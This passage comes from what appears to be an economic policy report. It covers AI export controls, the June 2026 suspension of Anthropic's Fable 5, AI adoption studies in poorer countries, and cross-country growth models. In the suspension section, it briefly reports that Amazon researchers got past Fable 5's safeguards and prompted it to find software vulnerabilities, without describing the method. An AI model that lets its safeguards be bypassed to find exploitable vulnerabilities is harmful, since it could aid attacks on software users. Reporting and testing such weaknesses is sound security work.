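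Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt in those five countries. Microsoft can equip a data centre in Brazil without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment, while a Brazilian cloud company has to apply for one. The rule may therefore shift ownership of the chips in Brazil, and the profits from them, to the North more than it reduces the number of chips there.

The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad because they can't import them. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that writes export controls, presented it as a way to close that gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies from China or another embargoed country. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work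 over a network count as one. Operators already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

This control still applies after the chip is sold. If a Malaysian company buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, the change of use can require an American licence. In Findlay's model, a machine belongs to the South once the South has paid for it, whereas under the November rule the seller's government keeps some control over how the buyer uses the chip.

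The rule is too new to have a measurable effect on the five countries. In China, where the record is longer, smuggled chips and domestic production have replaced some of the lost imports. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. So far, the controls have affected China more like a steep price rise, which Findlay's model can handle, than a complete cut-off. A small importer that lost its licence would not have a chip industry or a smuggling network on China's scale.

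### Exporting complete AI systems

The US government restricts some sales but promotes others. In July 2025, President Trump set up a programme for exporting AI infrastructure, tools and models to allies as one package. Participating companies get faster export licences, priority in federal lending and diplomatic support abroad. The programme is now called American SI Exports because the Commerce Department uses "super intelligence" for AI.

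By July 2026 the department had received 78 applications, three times as many as it expected (IANS 2026, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*). In November it chose the first 33 consortia, one of which includes the software company Salesforce (Stan 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Companies could not apply for help with specific export deals until 30 November, Sina Finance reports, so there are no deliveries to assess yet.

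Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If they are right, the value of the contracts will overstate how much AI the programme brings to importers. A country that buys its chips, cloud and models from one consortium will probably find it harder to change supplier later.

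In June 2026 the US government's willingness to bar foreigners abruptly from the best American models gave customers another reason to hesitate. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that it showed policymakers no longer valued the strategy behind the programme.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It restored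 Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, but restored Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, first to a set of American organisations.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that result, though an American government testing centre agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

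Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American law had not generally treated foreigners' remote use of American software as an export. The government published no criteria for the order and at first made no exceptions for allies. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* describes the result as a de facto licensing regime for American models.

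The suspension also allowed a rare measurement of what users lose in a cut-off. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who used Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. The study measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that were accepted within seven days. During the suspension, most of the 297 switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard coding test. Their acceptance rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). They also opened about as many pull requests during the suspension as before the release, 5.0 a day against 4.8.

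For these developers, Fable 5 was not an essential input. But they'd had it for only three days, too little time to reorganise their work around it. About 93 per cent of their pull requests already succeeded before the release, which left little room for a better model to help. The success rate is also a weak guide to quality, because in a sample that Hua checked, developers had approved 95 per cent of the merged changes themselves, including their own code. Their fallback came from the same company, and an order covering every American model would have forced them to use open-weight models or go back to writing the code themselves.

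Italy went through something closer to that in spring 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks after an order from the Italian data-protection authority. Hua cites a study that compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found no change in the overall output of the experienced ones. But AI did far less of a programmer's work in 2023 than it does today, so the same ban would probably do more harm now.

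China has faced the longest exclusion. OpenAI has blocked Chinese access to its API since July 2024, and Anthropic stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. Chinese firms could use domestic models instead, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen in a country that has none.

### What the threat alone costs

After the June order, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Other suppliers saw an opportunity. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download the day after the order, and that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model a day later. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of the risk of export controls. Models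 take longer than that to train, so the order can have influenced only the timing and marketing of these releases. Rio built its model on Alibaba's Qwen, so the city still depends on foreign developers, though on Chinese ones.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to build their own AI in the same way, because no assurance from a supplier is fully credible.

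Firms can protect themselves more cheaply by keeping an open-weight model on standby. If this adds 10 per cent to the AI bill in the rented-AI extension, b rises from 0.02 to 0.022, and the South ends up with 115 machines per 100 units of Northern output instead of 120, even if the cut-off never comes. The protection is also incomplete, because although no government can recall weights a firm has already downloaded, China could restrict the next generation of its companies' models.

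### What the leaders need from others

American AI companies depend on foreign suppliers too, above all TSMC, the South Korean memory makers and ASML, which makes lithography machines for printing circuits. If one of these supplies stopped, American companies would keep the chips they had but get few new ones, which would put them in the position of Findlay's South.

If Taiwan and the Netherlands count as part of the North, most of this dependence is within the North. South Korea is the clearest case of an AI importer that the leaders need. Its relationship with them resembles Sasaki's 2008 variant of the model, in which Northern firms use the Southern good as an input and growth in each region depends on conditions in both.

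These governments have so far used their positions alongside the United States rather than against it. The Netherlands has not let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China since 2019, when Washington pressed it to refuse. Cutting off the United States in the same way would be hard, because TSMC and ASML need American customers and technology. The United States also applies its export rules to many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, and the November rule kept that provision, with worldwide scope.

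China mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90 per cent of them, and it has used this position directly. Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed case-by-case licences for seven of these metals, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. As a result, exports of rare-earth magnets in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, by Chinese customs figures, and Ford and Suzuki briefly stopped production at some plants. Exports recovered over the summer as China issued more licences.

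In October 2025 China added five more rare earths, some processing equipment, and some battery and graphite materials to its export controls. It also claimed authority over foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips. After talks with Washington, it suspended the October measures for a year. In return, the United States delayed for a year a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. On 9 November 2026, China extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The April 2025 licensing rules are still in force.

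The October controls thus won China a concession while they were suspended, an effect that would not show up in price and trade data. In June 2026 China also restricted exports to ten American entities, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build a supply chain outside China. In *China Hits Back*, Shanghai Metals Market considers these restrictions largely symbolic for China's magnet exports but expects them to delay American rare-earth and defence projects and raise their costs.

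American officials are looking for other sources of critical minerals. By July 2026 they had signed more than 28 agreements on these minerals, according to IANS. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that in August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China's hold on supply will weaken only slowly.

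Rare earths offer only a limited lesson for AI. The production lines that stopped in 2025 made cars, not chips or servers. China is also one of the AI leaders, so its leverage over the United States doesn't mean a typical importer has any.

### Headquarters and factories

Liu and Turobov (2026), of the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, studied how widely such positions are spread. Their *AI supply chain country report* divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. An element is anything needed to develop, build or run AI systems, such as helium, chip design or data-centre capacity. The report records which elements each of 47 countries and territories supplies.

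A country can hold a position either because a company headquartered there supplies the element, wherever the factory is, or because a plant there produces it, whoever owns the plant. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one is made in Switzerland. Vietnam's own companies supply one element, while plants in Vietnam supply four, including chip assembly and testing for other firms.

The difference affects what each government could withhold. Switzerland could order its companies to stop selling, but they make at least eight of the nine elements abroad, where other governments may object. Vietnam could close a plant or hold up its shipments, but foreign companies account for at least three of its four positions, and they could build the next plant elsewhere. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of position is enough to establish government control.

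Liu and Turobov find that the United States and China have several elements in most or all layers. Japan has a few elements in each of many layers, and most European countries have several elements in fewer layers. Many countries in South America, Africa, South-East Asia, the Gulf and Eastern Europe have only a few elements, often in one or two layers. Liu and Turobov profile three African countries: Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa. Only South Africa is also one of the five countries where Cassava is installing chips.

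A count of positions does not measure power, because it gives every element the same weight. Being the only source of a machine counts for as much as being one of many sources of helium. Yet the Netherlands could do far more damage by withholding ASML's machines than another country could by withholding nine elements that have rival suppliers.

Liu and Turobov also compared these positions with 117 policy documents. Four of the 137 elements accounted for about a third of the references: public subsidies, standards bodies, rules on where data is held, and national datasets. A third of the elements appeared in no document. Some governments may therefore hold positions they have never thought of using in a negotiation.

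### Who has something to withhold

To sort countries by leverage, we can ask whether a country supplies something the leaders could not replace within a year or so, and whether its own government could stop the supply. The answers are a matter of judgement, especially for the middle group.

| Group | Examples | What they could withhold | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much to withhold | United States | Chip designs, cloud services, frontier models | Chinese open-weight models; need for foreign factories and minerals |
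| Much to withhold | China | Refined rare earths, future open-weight models | Need for foreign memory and chipmaking equipment |
| Much to withhold | Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands | Chip fabrication, memory, lithography machines | Need for American customers and technology |
| In between | Switzerland, Japan, Australia | Specialised parts, materials, minerals | Rival suppliers for many of these goods |
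| In between | Vietnam, Malaysia, United Arab Emirates | Chip assembly, data-centre sites | Foreign ownership; other possible locations |
| Little to withhold | Kenya, Nigeria and most other importers | Mainly their own custom | Leaders could do without it |

Japan might belong in the first group, since it makes some chipmaking materials and equipment that are hard to obtain elsewhere. Findlay's assumption of one-way dependence fits the last group well.

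A country that can't retaliate has to rely on having more than one seller. It has that choice with models, since a Kenyan firm that lost access to American ones could run a Chinese open-weight model if it had the hardware. The Fable 5 suspension suggests that switching to a somewhat weaker model makes little difference in routine programming. The country has much less choice of chips, because most of Huawei's small output will probably go to Chinese data centres.

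## Experiments and usage data: how much AI adds to output in importing countries

If its AI supply is cut off, an importing country loses only the output that AI was adding. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI adds for small businesses, schools and farms in poorer countries. In the most reliable studies, they give AI to some people at random and compare them with people who don't get it. The participants were already producing without AI, so it was not an essential input for them, but the studies can show how much it helps.

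### What the field experiments found

Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Between May and November 2023, they gave a random half of the owners access on WhatsApp to an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser. Four in five of the 640 owners had never used generative AI, the researchers write in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

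The researchers detected no average effect on revenue or profit. In the published version of the study, they split the owners by how well their businesses had been doing beforehand. The weaker businesses did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while the stronger ones may have gained over 15 per cent. If the two groups were equally large, the average gain would be about 2.5 per cent, which would be easy to miss in a trial of this size.

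Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they followed different parts of it. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the stronger owners questioned the chatbot until they got tailored advice, while the weaker ones followed generic tips. In both accounts, the result depended on the owner's judgement, which buying AI tokens does not provide.

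*Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI narrowed the productivity gap between more and less educated people. Some of the gap remained, and it also appeared in a follow-up exercise without AI. The results probably differ from those in Kenya because the work was different. AI can do much of a set task, but a shopkeeper who asks it how to raise profits still has to decide which suggestion suits the shop.

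Other field studies, all of which the World Bank describes, have found larger benefits:

| Place | Who used AI | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Pupils, for an hour a week over eight months | Tutored them in mathematics by text message | About one extra year of learning, for some $5 a pupil |
| Kenya | Mothers at 40 health facilities | Answered their questions in Swahili | More knowledge, and more visits for care |
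| Bangladesh | Eye-screening services | Read images for a complication of diabetes | Nearly 40 per cent more patients screened a day |
| Telangana, India | Smallholder farmers | Forecast the weather | Some spent up to a third more on their farms; others saved up to $560 |

Only the Telangana study comes close to measuring output, and higher spending on a farm does not necessarily mean a bigger harvest. Better schooling raises output years later, when the pupils start work. The gain in Ghana may also be smaller than it sounds, because an extra year's worth of learning is not much in schools where pupils learn little in a year.

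The economist Daniel Björkegren and his colleagues studied teachers in Sierra Leone who could ask an AI assistant questions on WhatsApp. The World Bank reports that the teachers increasingly used it instead of searching the web because its advice was cheaper and more useful. A web search used about 2.5 megabytes of mobile data, while an AI answer used less than one kilobyte, according to Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority*. AI therefore partly made up for a poor internet connection. These findings cover teachers' usage and costs, not whether their pupils learned more.

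The largest effect on revenue came from an experiment in which researchers told start-ups in an accelerator programme how other firms had used AI successfully. The start-ups then adopted AI 44 per cent more, and their revenues almost doubled. They could presumably have bought the same AI services beforehand but hadn't known what to do with them. Firms in accelerators are unusually keen to grow, though, so a typical shop or workshop would probably gain much less.

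More evidence on ordinary office work should arrive by 2028. *Generative AI and Productivity in the Global South*, a registered trial at a large financial organisation in Uganda, will compare staff who get an AI tool with staff who work as usual. It is due to end in December 2027. The Kenyan trial used a model from 2023, so it provides little evidence about AI agents, which can carry out whole tasks instead of giving advice.

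### What usage figures count

Usage figures cover far more countries than experiments do, but each organisation counts something different:

| Who measured it | What they counted | Importing or poorer countries | Leading or richer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, early 2026 | People aged 15–64 who used generative AI | United Arab Emirates 70.1% | United States 31.3% |
| World Bank, April 2025 | ChatGPT users per 100 internet users | 0.7 in low-income countries, 4.7 in lower-middle-income ones | Nearly 25 in high-income countries |
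| World Bank, 2026 | Formal firms with five or more workers that use a chatbot | 20% on average in six developing countries | United States 34% |
| Anthropic | A country's share of Claude use, divided by its share of the working-age population | India 0.27, Nigeria 0.20 | – |

According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3 per cent. The United Arab Emirates ranked first and the United States 21st. The Emirates import their chips, so dependence on foreign hardware evidently doesn't prevent wide use.

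A country's wealth seems to affect AI use more than whether it imports AI. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* put use in the Global North at 24.7 per cent in the second half of 2025, growing nearly twice as fast as in the Global South. *How to bridge the global AI divide* (Signé, 2026) gives 14.1 per cent for the South. Microsoft's Global North presumably includes rich importers such as Australia, so the gap is between rich and poor countries and would exist even if no country had to import AI.

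All these measures are incomplete. Microsoft's estimates cover selected websites and apps and leave out AI features inside office or company software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). The World Bank's ChatGPT figures count internet addresses, which overstates use where people own several devices, and they miss most use in China. The Anthropic figures come second-hand from Vishal Sachdev's undated notes, *Global Inequality in AI*, which also give Singapore, another importer, a score of 4.6. These figures cover only Claude, so a country where people prefer ChatGPT or DeepSeek scores low.

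Personal use of AI is a poor guide to how much it adds to output. A student who asks a chatbot for homework help once a month counts as one user, and so does a programmer who runs AI agents all day. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* describes people in rural Rwanda who talk through private worries with a chatbot, which may well do them good but adds nothing to measured output. But a bank that processes every loan application with AI might add no users to the count.

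Company surveys measure something closer to production. The World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States. Among firms with 20 or more workers, 42 per cent in the United States used AI agents or automated processes, compared with 14 per cent in the six developing countries. The gap was narrower among smaller firms, at 14 per cent compared with 8 per cent.

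About four in five firms in the six countries did not use a chatbot. The survey does not cover most workers in poorer countries, because nearly 90 per cent of workers there are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. Very little of these countries' output currently depends on AI.

### Is AI worth more or less where experts are scarce?

Björkegren, in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, explains why AI may help poorer countries least. Intelligence raises output when it is applied to things such as records, machines and the time of skilled staff, and poorer countries have less of all of these. For example, a stock-control program can't help a shop that keeps no records of its sales. Some economists instead expect AI to help poorer countries most, because they have the fewest experts.

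Rich countries are adding AI to jobs that already exist. About 41 per cent of their workers are managers, technicians or professionals, against fewer than 10 per cent in low- and middle-income countries, so poorer countries have fewer such jobs to add it to. Björkegren doubts that a country would gain much by putting millions of data scientists to work for its smallholder farms, because other things limit what the farms can grow.

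The World Bank starts from the same shortage but is more hopeful, because even a mediocre reading of a scan is valuable where there is no specialist to read it. It recommends what it calls small AI, meaning cheap tools that each do one job on equipment people already have. For example, an app called Nuru diagnoses crop diseases from a photo of a leaf and has done better than agricultural advisers. It works without an internet connection, and the only imported machine it needs is a phone.

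A simple formula can bring the two arguments together. Let I be the amount of expert thinking available, from people and AI combined, and C the amount of everything it works on, such as medicines, equipment and records. If output is the square root of I × C, an extra unit of expert thinking adds

½ × √(C / I).

Its value therefore depends on the ratio of C to I. Björkegren notes that Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people and the United States has 37, so the United States has 18.5 times as much medical expertise per person. If it also had 10 times as much of everything else in a clinic, an extra hour of expertise would be worth 36 per cent more in Kenya than in the United States. If it had 40 times as much, the hour would be worth 32 per cent less in Kenya.

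The formula also predicts that the shortage of C will matter more as AI gets cheaper. Each additional AI reading of a scan raises I, so the next one is worth less unless the clinic also gets more medicine and staff. This fits the World Bank's examples, most of which bring expertise to places that had almost none. Small AI may produce large gains at first and then run into the limits that Björkegren describes.

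Wages give some indirect evidence on the present ratio. Björkegren reports that a college degree raises pay slightly more in lower-income countries, which suggests that expertise is valuable there. But many graduates earn more by moving abroad or by working on rich countries' problems in call centres, so their pay may overstate the value of their skills to the local economy.

Björkegren acknowledges that his argument could fail if some kinds of intelligence became thousands of times cheaper, because small manufacturers could then use AI for product designs and advertising campaigns they would never have hired anyone to make. He also notes that countries with few professionals may have fewer people and licensing laws standing in the way of AI that replaces professional work.

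### What holds adoption back

When the World Bank asked firms that didn't use AI for their main reason, they most often named a lack of knowledge or the cost. Because the price of a given AI task has fallen steeply, that cost may be mostly training and setup, but the survey did not break it down. Firms above the median for management practices were 17 per cent more likely to have adopted AI. Even so, 21 per cent of Nigerian firms that keep their books mainly by hand had started to use it, mostly through chatbots on mobile phones.

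AI in public services can run into several obstacles that more computing power would not remove, as happened when Google Health tested a system in clinics that screened photographs of patients' eyes for a complication of diabetes. The software rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in its training images. Uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute, and one clinic lost its internet connection for two hours.

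*Closing the Adoption Gap* (New America, 2026), by Akash Kapur and Gillian Rosenberg, attributes the gap between what AI can do and what people in the Global South do with it to scarce resources, limited state capacity and fragile institutions. Its evidence comes from interviews, surveys and case studies, which are good for identifying obstacles but cannot establish how much each one reduces output.

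Basic infrastructure is also limited in low-income countries, where fewer than half of people have electricity and about a quarter have internet access. Of the 3.4 billion people worldwide without mobile internet, about 3.1 billion live within range of a signal but don't use it, often because of the cost, so extending mobile networks would not solve most of the problem. Cost also limits rural electricity. Many power companies must sell it to poor households for less than it costs to supply, so they lose money on every extra unit and restrict the supply.

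A firm may also have good reasons not to want AI. Machines that cut and sew clothes have existed for decades, but factories in Bangladesh and Cambodia seldom use them because workers cost less. Shops in poorer countries likewise keep cashiers instead of installing cameras that let customers leave without queuing. In Findlay's terms, poorer countries have plenty of cheap labour, which is a substitute for the imported machine.

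### Power and skills before compute

The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (October 2026) says that "technology itself is no longer the biggest bottleneck" and lists infrastructure, data, skills and management as bigger ones. The World Bank lends governments money to build such things, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the firm survey and the start-up experiment also suggest that many firms could already get more AI than they know how to use.

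If the World Bank is right, Findlay's equation gives the wrong growth rate. Suppose that every machine in the coffee example needs electricity, and the South's power supply grows by only 2 per cent a year. The South can then put only 2 per cent more machines to work each year, however many it can afford. Its growth rate becomes

g_S = the smaller of σρθ and 2 per cent.

Northern spending on coffee still grows by 3 per cent a year. If owners go on exporting the same share of their coffee, its price rises by about 1 per cent a year. After 24 years, θ has risen from 0.5 to 0.63, enough to pay for growth of 3.8 per cent, but the South is growing by only 2 per cent. Its owners spend the rest of their export income on other imports or save it abroad.

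A country's response to better terms of trade can help show which shortage holds it back. If it is short of imported capital, investment should rise and growth should speed up, whereas if it is short of power or skills, the gains should mostly go to consumption or saving. For AI, the price data suggest a shortage of something other than compute. The call-centre country's exports bought about 25 times as much of the same AI work in 2026 as in 2024, yet most firms in the surveyed countries still used no chatbot. But adoption normally takes years, so two years of cheaper AI are a weak test.

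Findlay's model still partly applies to electricity shortages, because most countries import turbines, transformers and solar panels. A country that can't afford enough of these is short of imported capital, as in the model, but the capital it lacks is power equipment rather than computing hardware. The model fits shortages of skills and records less well, because a country can't simply import ten years of schooling or a digital land register, and better terms of trade won't produce them quickly.

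Compute could still become the main constraint for heavier uses. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 per cent of the world's population but only 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, and only 5 per cent of the region's data centres are ready for AI. Firms there can rent compute abroad, so a lack of local data centres matters less than a lack of machines would in a factory. But AI agents need far more compute than chatbots, so a rise in chip rents would affect a country much more if its firms began to automate whole processes.

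Countries that export office work may lose customers as AI spreads. The World Bank notes that one large freelance platform reported a 39 per cent fall in 2025 in the jobs its clients outsourced to developing countries. That fall could partly reflect business lost to rival platforms, and other studies found that AI increased outsourcing or had no measurable effect. If AI does reduce outsourcing, the Philippines, where about 1.3 million people work in outsourced business services, would be one of the countries most at risk.

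### AI's share of investment

No one seems to have published an estimate of AI's share of total investment in importing countries. The nearest figures cover foreign investment. Data centres accounted for more than a fifth of the world's greenfield foreign investment (money that companies spend on building new sites abroad) in 2025, and developing countries attracted about 40 per cent of the new data-centre projects. But foreign investment is only a small part of most countries' total investment, and a few countries, such as Brazil, Malaysia, India and Thailand, receive much of the data-centre money.

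Cassava's chips for five African countries would cost about $400 million, roughly 0.6 per cent of one year's investment in South Africa alone. This assumes that South Africa invests about $64 billion a year, or 15 per cent of its annual output of about $427 billion, according to figures the World Bank uses. Buildings, power supply and other companies' purchases would raise the total, but probably not to more than a few per cent of South Africa's annual investment.

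With a share that small, the price of imported compute could hardly tie a country's growth to the North's. In the replaceable-AI extension, imported parts had a weight of 20 per cent, and the price of AI measured in coffee had to rise about ninefold before Southern growth fell from 6 to 3 per cent. If we lower the weight to 1 per cent and keep the elasticity of substitution at 0.5, which makes imported parts essential, the price would have to rise about 1,800-fold before growth fell by the same amount.

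This calculation leaves out rented compute and tokens, which don't count as investment. It also covers only a rise in price, whereas a complete cut-off of an essential input would stop investment however small its share. A country can come to depend on an input, as happened with electricity. Factories gained little from it until their owners had redesigned the buildings around electric motors, and after that a power cut stopped production. Few firms in importing countries have reorganised their work around AI, so a cut-off today would harm them much less than one in ten years might.

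## Simulations of AI and growth across countries

Field experiments measure what AI adds for a shopkeeper or a school today. To estimate how it will change the gap between countries over decades, economists write down a model economy, choose numbers for it and calculate how it develops. Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren (2026) pose the underlying question in the title of their November paper, *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* Other economists' estimates range from a gap that widens by a few per cent in ten years to one that widens fivefold in 25. Most of that range comes from their assumptions about how fast AI makes the leading countries grow.

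### A ten-year delay

The fivefold figure comes from Rafael Proenca, who makes grants for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. In Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), he treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as welding joints or filing taxes, and assigns each one to people or to machines. If machines do a share f of the tasks, K is the stock of machines and L the number of workers, output is

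Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f).

A 10 per cent increase in machines raises output by about 3 per cent when f is 0.3 and by about 9 per cent when f is 0.9. Automation therefore weakens the diminishing returns that bring growth back to the natural rate in Solow's theory. Proenca assumes that the leading countries automate everything within 15 years, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Their economies end up growing by 18 per cent a year, a rate he bases on a 2024 paper by Korinek and Suh.

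Poorer countries go through the same process D years later, because a firm automates a task only when the machine costs less than the worker. In Proenca's example, a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It replaces a worker who costs $65,000 in Seattle or $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. If the cost of such robots halves every three years, it dropped below the Seattle wage about a year ago and will drop below the Lilongwe wage in about 14 years. Lilongwe is therefore 15 years behind. In general,

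D = H × log₂(c),

where H is the time in which machine costs halve and c is how many times worse the ratio of machine costs to wages is in the poorer country. Here c is 32.5. Dear electricity and high interest rates raise c too, because they make the machine more expensive to run. A country with c = 10 would be ten years behind if machine costs halved every three years, but only five if they halved every eighteen months. So faster progress in AI shortens the delay, although each year of delay then costs more.

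Proenca checked the delay against Comin and Mestieri's data on when 25 technologies reached 139 countries over about two centuries. Poor countries got the internet roughly six years after rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after. These delays have been getting shorter, but the gap in how intensively countries use a technology once they have it has been widening. Smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. Proenca chose a ten-year delay because f measures how much of the economy's work machines do, which is closer to intensity of use than to arrival. Ten years is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, since buying a phone is very different from buying an automated factory.

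With these numbers, average income in the poorer countries after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. Both paths include the same 15-year takeoff, but a country that adopts at once also grows at 18 per cent for ten years, while one that adopts late spends ten years growing at its old rate. If the old rate was 2 per cent, the early adopter's income ends up between four and five times as high, depending on the compounding method.

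The result is therefore very sensitive to the leaders' final growth rate. Proenca mentions a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which AI experts expected roughly 5 per cent growth in 2050 if progress was rapid. If that were the final rate, the same ten-year delay would leave poorer countries about 25 per cent short of the no-delay path, not 80 per cent. His 18 per cent figure also requires robots that can do nearly all physical work. He concedes that if AI automated only cognitive tasks, his main point would matter much less, because poorer countries could specialise in physical work.

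Proenca puts the present value of the lost income at $1.2 quadrillion, or about eleven years of current world output. Shortening the delay by one year would recover $42.6 trillion, about 4 per cent of the total. Each year of delay cuts income by roughly 15 per cent, so the first year costs the most. By the tenth, nine years of delay have already cut income by three-quarters, and the same percentage cut removes much less.

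### After the leaders' takeoff

The calculation stops while the gap is at its widest, and Proenca describes four things that could happen next. Growth might stay high everywhere, leaving the gap at fivefold. The boost might fade in the leading countries first and in poorer countries later, which would close the gap. Growth might keep accelerating until the gap exploded, although income differences might stop mattering in a world that rich. Or poorer countries might grow faster than the leaders because they start with less capital, closing the gap while growth stayed high.

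Proenca would like to see the last of these but doesn't count on it, because it requires gains that poor countries can copy for free. He expects most of AI's gains to come built into expensive machines.

If growth stays high everywhere, countries end up with equal growth rates and a fixed gap between them, as in Findlay's long run. But in Proenca's model, the poorer country reaches 18 per cent growth because it automates on schedule, and it would do so even if it never traded with the leaders. Findlay's South would stop growing without trade.

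*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) contains an equation, which the paper does not simulate, for a country whose firms import AI instead of developing it. The effectiveness of the importer's AI, A, moves towards the world frontier, F, by a fixed fraction v of the distance each year:

change in A per year = v × (F − A).

The fraction v is larger for a country that trades more, attracts more foreign investment or has a better-prepared workforce. If the frontier grows at a steady rate g, the importer eventually grows at g too and stays at v/(v + g) of the frontier. With v at 10 per cent, it would stay at 77 per cent of the frontier if the frontier grew by 3 per cent a year, but at only 36 per cent if it grew by 18 per cent. Faster frontier growth therefore widens the relative gap to a new constant level, as in Krugman's 1979 model, where the South's share of the world's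 goods follows the same formula.

The gap widens permanently only if importing countries never finish catching up. Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft of Proenca's essay, argued that countries usually haven't. Large parts of the world still don't have reliable electricity, two generations or more after it became standard in rich countries. The few countries that did catch up began with exports made by cheap labour, and AI may automate that work. Proenca agreed that his assumption was probably too optimistic.

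### Capital that moves to the leaders

Later studies of this question usually start from a model published by economists at the International Monetary Fund. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) represents AI as "robots", a separate kind of capital that can closely replace labour. The model's rich and poor countries differ fundamentally only in how much output they get from the same labour and capital. The paper then simulates an improvement in robots in both countries.

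The rich country already uses more robots because it is more productive and so has higher wages. If robots account for 10 per cent of its costs and 2 per cent of the poor country's, robots that do the same work for 10 per cent less will cut costs by about 1 per cent in the rich country and 0.2 per cent in the poor one. The rich country also has more ordinary capital for the robots to work with. The same invention therefore helps the rich country more, even though both countries can use it.

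Investment then follows the higher return. If savers can invest abroad, money moves "uphill", from the poor country to the rich one, and the poor country's output falls for a time. Robots thus reverse the flow in this report's earlier example, where Northern owners bought Southern machines because those machines earned more. In IPS's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen Gap Between Rich & Poor Nations* (2020), the economists wrote that the United States and China had very different opportunities early in their development from those Cambodia and Tanzania have now.

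Alonso and colleagues (*Journal of Monetary Economics*, 2022) also extend their model so that robots replace only unskilled workers, which makes the terms of trade matter. The poor country has relatively many unskilled workers and exports the goods they make. Once robots in the rich country can make the same goods, the price of those goods falls, and the poor country's terms of trade and output may decline permanently. In Findlay's model, the price of the South's exports falls because the South has grown too fast, and it recovers once the South slows down. Slower growth in the South does not reverse a fall caused by competition from robots.

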